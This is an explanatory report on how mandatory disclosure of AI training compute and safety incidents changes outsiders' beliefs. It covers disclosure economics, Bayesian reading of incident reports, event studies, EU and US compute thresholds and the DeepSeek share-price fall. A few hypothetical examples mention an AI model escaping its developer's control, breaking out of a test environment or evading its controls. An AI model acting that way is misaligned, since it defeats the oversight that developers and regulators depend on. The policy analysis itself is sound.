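# How Required Disclosure of AI Training Compute and Safety Incidents Affects Outside Beliefs

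## What disclosure can change and how the change is measured

AI disclosure rules are laws that require companies building advanced AI models to report facts about their work that outsiders could not otherwise learn. Most of these rules concern training compute or safety incidents. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its developer's control, though laws define the term more narrowly. Some schemes also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

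Supporters of disclosure rules expect them to help outside observers (investors, regulators, rival developers, customers and the public) judge developers more accurately and act on that judgement. Direct evidence is scarce, because most reports go to regulators in confidence and California's first public summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. However, economists have studied for decades when disclosure changes beliefs in other markets and how to detect the change.

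### What developers report, and who sees it

Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins, so lawmakers impose extra duties above a set amount, called the compute threshold. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on models trained mainly on genetic sequence data with more than 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

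An incident report, by contrast, requires someone at the company to notice the event, decide that it counts, and describe what happened and why. Two developers that had the same incidents could therefore file quite different reports.

Kolt and colleagues propose that details of training, including compute, go only to governments, since rivals could exploit them. Descriptions of incidents and near misses would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that contribute reports of their own. Investors and the general public would receive nothing directly. According to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026, no broad US rule requires developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

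A report can directly change the beliefs only of those who receive it. Suppose a developer confidentially tells a regulator that one of its models broke out of a test environment. The regulator has reason to think worse of that developer, but investors and customers have not seen the report, so their beliefs stay the same. They may learn something indirectly if the regulator opens a visible investigation or restricts the model. If it does neither, they cannot tell whether it received no report, received one and judged the incident harmless, or lacked the staff to follow up.

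Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing the developer's name from some reports before other companies see them. Readers of an anonymous report can revise their opinion of the industry, or of a technique that many developers use, but not of the developer responsible.

### From report to belief to action

A report has practical consequences only through the people who read it. An investor might sell shares or demand better terms. A regulator might inspect the developer or write a new rule, and a customer might buy elsewhere. A rival might speed up or slow down its own work. If developers expect such reactions, they may change their behavior before any report is due.

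Disclosure can fail before a developer files a report. A developer with poor monitoring will miss incidents, and Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may also misreport, deliberately or by accident. They add that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously, since they can't report dangers they haven't looked for.

Whether a disclosure changes beliefs also depends on the reader. A report that confirms what everybody already assumed changes no one's mind, however important its subject. A compute figure means little to a customer who does not know whether 10²⁶ operations is a lot. Readers who cannot check a report also have to decide how far to trust it.

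Even a reader who has changed her mind may be unable to act. Kolt and colleagues write that, to use the reports it receives, a government body needs enough security to protect them, technical competence to understand them, legal authority and resources to respond, and independence from the companies concerned. A regulator without legal authority, or a customer with no comparable product to switch to, can become much better informed with no effect on anybody.

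### Why firms might disclose without a law

A developer with a good safety record has an obvious reason to publish it, so it may be unclear why a law is needed. Two economists proved a theorem based on this intuition in 1981. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know this range, and they know that the seller knows the exact number and may stay silent but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller cannot gain from vagueness, so he states the true number.

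The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the seller of a good product and the seller of a poor one make the same statement. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so they offer a price between the values of the two. The seller of the good product could have earned more by proving its quality, so he would not have made that statement. Sellers of different quality therefore make different statements, and buyers can infer the quality of each.

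Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. He also meant the model to cover a regulated firm reporting to a regulator. In equilibrium, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

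CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes a process economists call unravelling, in which the best firm discloses first, then the second best, and so on. Suppose five developers had zero, one, two, three and four incidents last year. If all stay silent, outsiders assume each had the average, two. The developer with none publishes its record, and the average for the silent ones rises to 2.5. The developer with one now looks worse than it is, so it publishes too, and the average rises to three. Eventually only the developer with four incidents has nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders can infer its record from its silence.

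The theorem depends on strong assumptions, the most important being that the buyer can verify what the seller discloses. Milgrom explicitly includes even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Safety incidents violate this assumption. A seller can open a box and count the apples, but a developer that had no incidents has nothing comparable to show, because an empty record looks the same whether nothing happened, nobody noticed or somebody hid the evidence. A developer with a bad record can therefore stay silent and pass for one with nothing to report.

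The expense of disclosure is another obstacle. Grossman acknowledged that his theorem fails when disclosure is expensive, since a seller with a fairly good product may stay silent if the better price would not cover the expense. Buyers can then no longer assume that a silent seller has the worst product. For AI developers the expense is mostly indirect. Kolt and colleagues mention the loss of commercial secrets, damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits.

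Training compute is easier to verify than the absence of incidents, at least in principle, but audiences may disagree about whether more of it is good. A large training run may impress investors, alarm the public and bring a developer under a stricter legal regime. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a firm that does not know what its audience wants may find silence safer than disclosure. Firms also disclose less under rules that require any disclosure to be entirely public, according to the abstract of the underlying paper by Bond and a co-author. Under such rules, a firm that would have disclosed privately to a sympathetic reader may disclose nothing.

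Milgrom also examined a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer is not fooled, but he learns less than he would from the full set. Readers of a long safety document with results from dozens of tests are in much the same position when the developer chooses the highlights.

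These failures are the case for a mandate. Grossman saw no role for government in encouraging disclosure where it is free and outsiders can check that it is complete. He allowed that a legal duty to disclose seems useful where buyers do not know what to ask, as with the many possible hidden defects of a house. AI incidents fit this condition well. But he worried that under a broad duty, sellers who fear being sued for omitting something will disclose so much, relevant or not, that buyers can no longer judge quality from it. Because his theorem assumed that disclosure has no costs, he advised treating its policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

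### What an incident report says about a developer

A mandate also changes what people should infer from silence. If all developers must report their incidents and do so, a year without a report is good news. The less fully developers comply, the less reassuring it is, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact relationship.

Imagine that one developer in five is careless. In a given year a careless developer has an incident with probability 0.6 and a careful one with probability 0.2. Before any report, an observer puts the chance that a particular developer is careless at 0.20. If developers report every incident, the chance after a report is

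P(careless | report) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

The report more than doubles the observer's estimate of the chance that the developer is careless. That chance is still no more than half, because careful developers are four times as common and also have incidents.

Careless developers may report a smaller share of their incidents than careful ones do, either because they conceal them or because they monitor their systems badly and never find out. If careless developers report 30% of incidents and careful developers report 90%, the probability of a report in a given year is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for a careless developer and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a careful one. Because these are equal, a report carries no information about carelessness, which makes it neutral news in Milgrom's terms. If careless developers report only 10%, a report is evidence that the developer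 is careful.

| Share of incidents that careless developers report | Share that careful developers report | Chance of carelessness after a report | Chance after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.22 |

With these incident rates, a report is bad news only if careless developers report their incidents at more than a third of the rate that careful developers do. An observer therefore needs some idea of reporting rates to conclude anything from a count of incidents, but these rates are the hardest thing for outsiders to observe.

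The effect on action can be abrupt. Suppose a regulator has enough inspectors to visit any developer whose chance of being careless exceeds 0.30. It visits every developer that files a report when reporting is complete, but none in the other two cases.

All of this assumes an observer who knows the reporting rates. If careless developers report 10% of incidents and careful ones 90%, but an observer believes reporting is complete, the observer will put the chance that a developer is careless after a report at 0.43, when the correct figure is 0.08. The observer will also trust silent developers too much, putting their chance of carelessness at 0.11 instead of 0.22. One can measure the damage by the average squared gap between an observer's probability and the truth, where the truth is one for a careless developer and zero for a careful one, so a lower score is better. The score is 0.16 with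 no disclosure, 0.14 with complete reporting, and 0.19 with selective reporting that the observer takes for complete.

That last case is an example of backfire, in which disclosure leaves observers less accurate, or conduct less safe, than no disclosure would have. Beliefs become less accurate in the example only because the reader misunderstands how the reports came about. An observer who knows the true rates will be at least as accurate on average with the reports as without them, since she can always ignore them. Conduct can become less safe even when every reader is well informed, as when a developer cuts back its testing to avoid having results to disclose.

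### Effects on other firms

News about one firm can change what people believe about other firms, an effect called contagion. This is a reasonable response when the firms share whatever caused the problem. If a developer reports that a common training method produced a model that evades its controls, customers of every company using that method have learned something about the models they rely on. They would have much less reason to react if the developer reported that an employee had left a password in a public file.

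The competitive effect works in the opposite direction, with rivals gaining from one firm's bad news. Customers who leave the developer that had the incident may switch to a rival, so the rival's prospects may improve even if people now think AI is somewhat more dangerous in general.

Both effects can operate at once, and share prices reflect only their sum. If contagion takes 3% off a rival's value while the competitive effect adds 2%, its shares fall by 1%. If a rival's price does not move, both effects may be absent, or both may be strong and cancel out. Researchers try to separate the effects by comparing rivals. They expect more contagion among companies with similar technology and larger gains in business among companies that sell to the same customers.

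### Event studies

Nobody can observe a belief directly, but shareholders leave a daily trace of theirs in prices. An event study measures how much of a share's movement around an announcement the movement of the whole market does not explain. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard procedure. The researcher fixes the date of the event and an event window around it, often the day itself and the day after. From an earlier period, for instance the preceding 120 trading days, the researcher estimates how the share usually moves with the market. This relation, the market model, has a constant α and a slope β. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the market model predicts:

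AR = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the return on the share and Rₘ is the return on the market over the same day. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%, the model predicts that the share will fall by 1.2%. If the share actually fell by 5% that day, its abnormal return was −3.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over the window.

MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. He compared each figure with analysts' forecasts, since investors should react only to the part they did not expect. On announcement day, the average abnormal return was about +0.97% when earnings clearly beat the forecast and −0.68% when they clearly fell short. When earnings were close to the forecast, it was indistinguishable from zero. Prices had already drifted by about 1% in the direction of the coming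 news over the previous twenty trading days. A developer's compute figure could likewise produce no abnormal return if analysts had already estimated it well from chip purchases.

The method's main weakness for AI is that it needs many events. Because share prices move for many reasons, a single abnormal return may be chance. MacKinlay calculated how often a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a real effect of a given size when abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%.

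| Number of events | Chance of detecting a 0.5% effect | Chance of detecting a 1% effect | Chance of detecting a 2% effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 9% | 20% | 61% |
| 20 | 20% | 61% | 99% |
| 50 | 42% | 94% | nearly 100% |

With one event, a researcher would miss a true effect of 2% about five times in six. If the standard deviation is 4%, as it may be for volatile shares or a window of several days, the chance of detecting a 2% effect in five events drops from 61% to 20%. Finding no effect in a handful of announcements is therefore weak evidence that investors did not care.

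Studying many companies on the same day adds less evidence than it seems to. The figures in the table assume that abnormal returns are independent across companies, and MacKinlay warns that this assumption fails when event windows overlap. If twenty technology shares fall together after one announcement, they amount to much closer to one observation than twenty. This matters particularly for contagion, where several firms react to the same news.

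The online textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that an abnormal return only describes a deviation from a prediction. To attribute that deviation to a disclosure, a researcher has to rule out other news from the same day. Even then, the return reflects expected profits rather than beliefs about safety. Investors who read about an alarming incident might conclude that the model is more capable than they had thought, and the price could rise even as they became more worried about safety.

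The method does not work for a company whose shares do not trade on an exchange, because there is no daily price to measure. Private funding rounds produce valuations, but these are negotiated and come months apart, with much other news in between. Researchers can instead look at the share prices of listed suppliers, investors or rivals, but those prices also reflect many other things. The problem is milder for large listed companies that develop AI themselves. If the AI division makes up 5% of a company's value, news that cuts the division's value by a fifth moves the share price by 1%, which is nearly undetectable in a single event, as the table shows.

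### Difference-in-differences

Researchers often use difference-in-differences to estimate how a disclosure rule changed conduct over months or years. They compare the change in a group subject to the rule with the change over the same period in a similar group that is not. Suppose that accidents at sites with a new reporting duty fall from 10 a year to 7, while accidents at comparable sites without the duty fall from 10 to 9. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between the two changes, a reduction of 2 accidents a year. The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Nobody can observe this, but similar trends before the rule make it more plausible. Contagion can also distort the comparison by changing behaviour at the sites without the duty. A reporting duty tends to raise the number of reported accidents whatever happens to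 safety, so researchers prefer outcomes that were recorded in the same way before and after the rule, such as deaths. The method is harder to apply to frontier AI because there are few developers to compare, and those above a compute threshold differ from those below it in size, money and much else.

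## Rules on reporting training compute and what outsiders learn from them

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union use training compute mainly to decide which developers must meet other requirements, such as testing their models or reporting incidents. The EU also requires developers to report how much compute they used, but only to the European Commission, its executive body. Investors, customers and the public therefore learn very little from these rules about a model's training compute.

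### The US executive order

According to Kolt and colleagues, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and held the models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on national defence. The reports went to federal officials, and no compute figure from them appears to have become public.

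President Trump revoked the order after less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier models" but relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody outside government can tell whether the earlier reports changed any official's opinion of a developer.

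### The EU's AI Act

Developers in the EU face two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify, even if it used 10²⁴ FLOP.

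The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing resources before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains the method. A developer can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones despite its training compute, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will consider benchmark scores and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept added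 safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public receives only a summary of the content used for training.

Outsiders may eventually learn a little more from an official list. The provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No official list appears to exist as of October 2026, and even a complete one would not need to include compute figures. A reader could infer that a listed model had probably crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, but not by how much. The inference would sometimes be wrong, because the Commission can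 also designate models below the threshold if it considers them equally capable.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

*SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what developers must publish when they release a model. The list includes the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither set of requirements includes a compute figure.

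The law requires a report only for models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, but the existence of a report is weak evidence that a model used that much compute. Developers may put the required information in a system card, which many of them publish anyway, so a reader may not know whether the law required the report.

### How developers estimate compute

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. This takes about two operations per parameter to produce an output (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A developer can therefore approximate the compute used in training as

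C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission applies the formula to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers may use either method, or a different one, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

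Both formulas leave open which computation belongs in the total. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, also counts because it changes the parameters, but a developer that applied the formula only to its initial training text would omit it.

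A developer may leave out the compute for the separate reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning. It may also leave out the compute for training the teacher model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a broader count of compute. It criticises a method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches of development. It warns that a developer could move much of a project's compute into exempt activities. It cites DeepSeek's published training cost, which it says left out a teacher model. The table compares the paper's proposals with the Commission's guidance.

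| Type of computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Leave out | Leave out if others made it; the developer's own recent releases may count |
| Training the developer's own teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count |
| Training attempts that the developer discards | Leave out if they only taught the researchers something | Count |
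| Testing for national security risks | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Count, since it changes the parameters | Leave out, with a justification that auditors can check |

Casper and colleagues exempt work from the compute count if it only reduces risks to society, because developers might otherwise do less of it to stay under a threshold. The Commission exempts tests but not safety training. The difference may be small in practice, since safety training usually needs much less compute than the initial training run.

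### Two honest estimates of one model

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the EU threshold.

One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. An older in-house model of the same size generated ten trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generating a token requires only the two operations per parameter that produce an output, so this step took 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

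Under the Commission's guidance, a developer that keeps its synthetic data private must count the compute used to generate them. In this example, that raises the reported total from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If the developer publishes all ten trillion tokens, it counts only the training compute and has no reason to notify, even though the model is the same.

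People who agree on which compute to count can still arrive at different totals. Suppose a developer plans to run 8,000 of the chips described above for 33 days. Before training, someone who expects 40% utilisation would forecast 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while someone who expects 50%, as in the Commission's own examples, would forecast 1.1 × 10²⁵. With a permitted error of 30%, a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could be on either side of the threshold.

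### What developers publish and outsiders estimate

Developers of models that anyone can download often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, or the chip-hours used in training. Outsiders can estimate training compute from these figures, as the European Commission did for eight models to justify its threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, had the lowest estimate, and one with 1 billion had the highest. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to compute.

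Developers of the leading commercial models usually keep these details secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Companies that build products on a model in the EU know slightly more, because the model's developer must give them documentation on its architecture and parameters. But the European Commission's FAQ does not list compute or the number of training tokens among the documentation's contents, so these companies may have only half of the formula's inputs.

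Other outsiders have to estimate training compute from clues such as a developer's chips, the length of a training run or the performance of similar models. The uncertainty can be large even for simple questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind AI models, counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. It could not be sure whether another 126, more than a third of the candidates, were also above that threshold.

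These estimates also matter to regulators, because the Commission has to suspect that a model is above the threshold before it can act without a notification. If a developer fails to notify it, the Commission can then classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

### What a compute figure means in 2026

More compute has generally produced more capable models, but the relationship is looser than a fixed threshold implies. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by training compute would put the older model ahead. OpenAI had focused more on refining GPT-5 after the initial training run.

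Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, far below the EU threshold. The threshold would then miss some models that are as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind in 2023. If companies meanwhile spend more on training, the threshold will also cover many models that are not close to the most advanced.

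The EU is already facing the second problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

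Small differences between reported figures mean little even when two developers use similar methods. Reports of 2.0 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP could come from models with the same true compute, because a 30% error in each estimate is enough to explain the difference. A tenfold difference is much more informative, provided neither developer omitted a large teacher model from its count.

Supporters of compute thresholds know that compute is an imperfect measure, but argue mainly that it is available early, when there is no finished model to test and a regulator still has time to prepare. Casper and colleagues also cite Heim and Koessler, who argue that compute correlates with capabilities and risks and that outsiders can verify it. The European Commission adds that compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Small developers can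 see at once that they are well below the threshold and need not pay for an assessment of their models' capabilities.

Outsiders can verify a reported compute total only if they have access to the right records. An auditor could compare the total with chip-hours and electricity use, but would also need to know which experiments contributed to the model and where its synthetic data came from. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to produce an itemised report that auditors can check. The EU notification requires only the total and a description of the method, although the AI Office can ask for more.

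Compute is easier to defend as a way to select models for closer examination than as a measure of how dangerous they are. The EU partly uses it this way, since developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to plan to replace the metric as well as raise the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions that contain the threshold.

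### Whether anyone has acted on a report

There is no public evidence that a required compute report has led an investor to buy or sell shares. The reports are confidential, so researchers have no announcement date around which to measure an abnormal return. An official EU list would give them one, but investors might already have guessed most of the names. The closest case so far is DeepSeek's training cost, which the company published voluntarily before share prices fell in January 2025.

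The evidence on regulators is only slightly better. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, including by running its own evaluations and issuing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

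Compute may have helped the AI Office choose which developers to send requests to. The duties to evaluate and secure a model apply only to models with systemic risk, and crossing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute is the standard way to enter that class. But the office could have identified the leading developers without any notifications, and according to Mondaq's description, neither set of requests concerned compute.

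The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the office. The regulator's reason for sending these is much clearer, because the law requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish the summary, and anyone can see when it is missing. A missing compute notification is far harder to spot, because a developer below the threshold does not have to send one.

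### Whether developers stay below the thresholds

Developers have a reason to stay below a compute threshold that brings expensive duties. France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), so they evidently consider the burden significant. But no developer is publicly known to have redesigned a model to avoid a threshold, and the two governments' preference for lighter regulation does not show that any has.

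Researchers could look for avoidance by counting models on either side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If many fall just below it and few just above, some developers have probably limited their compute to avoid the rules. Economists use the same method to detect people who keep their income just under a tax threshold. It would be difficult here because developers below the threshold don't routinely notify the EU, and errors of 30% in compute estimates would make any cluster harder to detect. Developers also have other reasons to limit compute, such as its cost.

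The European Commission's guidance limits some ways of staying under the compute threshold. A developer that trains several smaller models and merges them must count the compute used for all of them, and one that builds existing weights into a new model must count the compute used to train those weights. But a developer near the threshold could pay people to write training data instead of generating it, which Casper and colleagues note is expensive but uses no compute. They suggest applying the rules to any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a development cost threshold. California, by contrast, imposes its heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

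Distillation could save much more compute. A developer could train a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keep it in-house and sell a student model that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. Only the teacher would exceed the threshold under the European Commission's rules, but the duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so the developer might argue that it has nothing to report. The Commission could reply that, according to its FAQ, in-house use also counts when it is essential to a product for others. It is unclear whether training a student model meets that test. If it does not, the AI Office could receive no notification about the largest model the developer has trained.

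## DeepSeek's published training cost and the share-price fall of January 2025

Because required compute reports are confidential, the best evidence on how investors react to a compute figure comes from a company that published one voluntarily. On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer affiliated with a hedge fund, released a language model called V3 and a technical report that put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*. The cost figure had been public for 32 days by then, although most commentators attributed the loss to DeepSeek.

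### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export controls. Training would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek described. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which put the cost at $5.576 million. Heise's *DeepSeek* notes that this price was hypothetical.

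DeepSeek said that this cost covered only the official training run. It excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see how much it contributes.

The report also gave outsiders what they needed to estimate training compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

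C ≈ 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's estimated training compute is a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 3% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place V3 far above the EU threshold. The lower estimate fits the reported GPU hours, since together they imply that the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed.

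On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step before it answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a later peer-reviewed account that put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. This is about 5% of the figure for V3.

### The month between publication and reaction

Some readers saw the importance of the V3 figure at once, but Nvidia's shares did not collapse then. On 26 December the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it now seemed possible to train a model close to the best for less than $6 million. He noted that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought V3 looked like the stronger model.

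R1 came out on a Monday when American stock exchanges were closed for a holiday. The newsletter Stratechery covered it the next day and mentioned its low cost, although the newsletter's author later admitted he had not anticipated the wider implications. According to another newsletter, Surface Area, people on X had debated nearly every aspect of the story by 23 January, including how much DeepSeek had really spent. Markets were calm on 23 and 24 January.

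Zhao (2025) reports in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that on Sunday 26 January DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. According to Surface Area, people on social media widely expected that evening that Nvidia's shares would fall. The shares lost 17% on Monday, and American Google searches for DeepSeek peaked on Tuesday.

New information can explain much of the delay from 26 December to 20 January. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and science problems, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60. Investors who had seen V3 as a cheap copy of last year's models had good reason to reconsider.

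The following week is harder to explain in the same way. R1's weights, test scores and prices were available for four trading days before the fall. During that time, outsiders could run the model and see how many people were downloading the app, but they learned little more about what it had cost to train, since running a model does not reveal that. The largest change was in how many people were paying attention. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, accordingly list R1's release on 20 January and its "market recognition" on 27 January as separate events.

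Attention to a fact can move prices even when investors already know it. Someone who understood the V3 figure in December might have kept her Nvidia shares because nobody else seemed worried, then sold once she expected others to sell. Event studies can also miss a delayed reaction. A researcher who measured abnormal returns around 26 December, when DeepSeek published the figure, would have missed the January fall.

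Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts about five families of AI models by selected communities on that social network between January 2025 and August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest weekly peak of the five, around the launch of R1, but discussion of it soon fell to a low level and never recovered.

### Whether the cost figure caused the fall

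Chance can't plausibly explain Nvidia's 17% loss in one day. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5%, so even if Nvidia's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, the market's fall would account for only 3 percentage points of the loss. It is harder to determine which news was responsible.

Kahn (2025), writing in Fortune on the day of the fall, gave the usual explanation for it. DeepSeek seemed to have matched the best American models at a fraction of the training cost, and AI developers spend much of their money on Nvidia's chips. If developers needed far fewer chips, Nvidia's future sales would be lower than investors had assumed.

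The newsletter Understanding AI doubted this because DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad for Nvidia, and because investors had, oddly, taken a week to react to R1. The newsletter thought it more plausible that somebody had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on imported chips.

The pattern of losses fits the tariff theory poorly. Tariffs would raise costs for companies that buy large numbers of chips, yet Meta's shares rose by 1.9% and Amazon's by 0.2%. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in the power companies Constellation and Vistra fell sharply. Chip tariffs would not obviously hurt a power company, but a drop in expected demand from data centres would. The theory also requires a leak, for which there is no public evidence.

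Investors may instead have worried that DeepSeek would take customers from American AI developers. This worry probably contributed to the fall in share prices, since Alphabet fell by 4.2% and Microsoft by 2.1%. But if competition had been the main concern, these companies should have fallen by more than Nvidia, which sold them chips.

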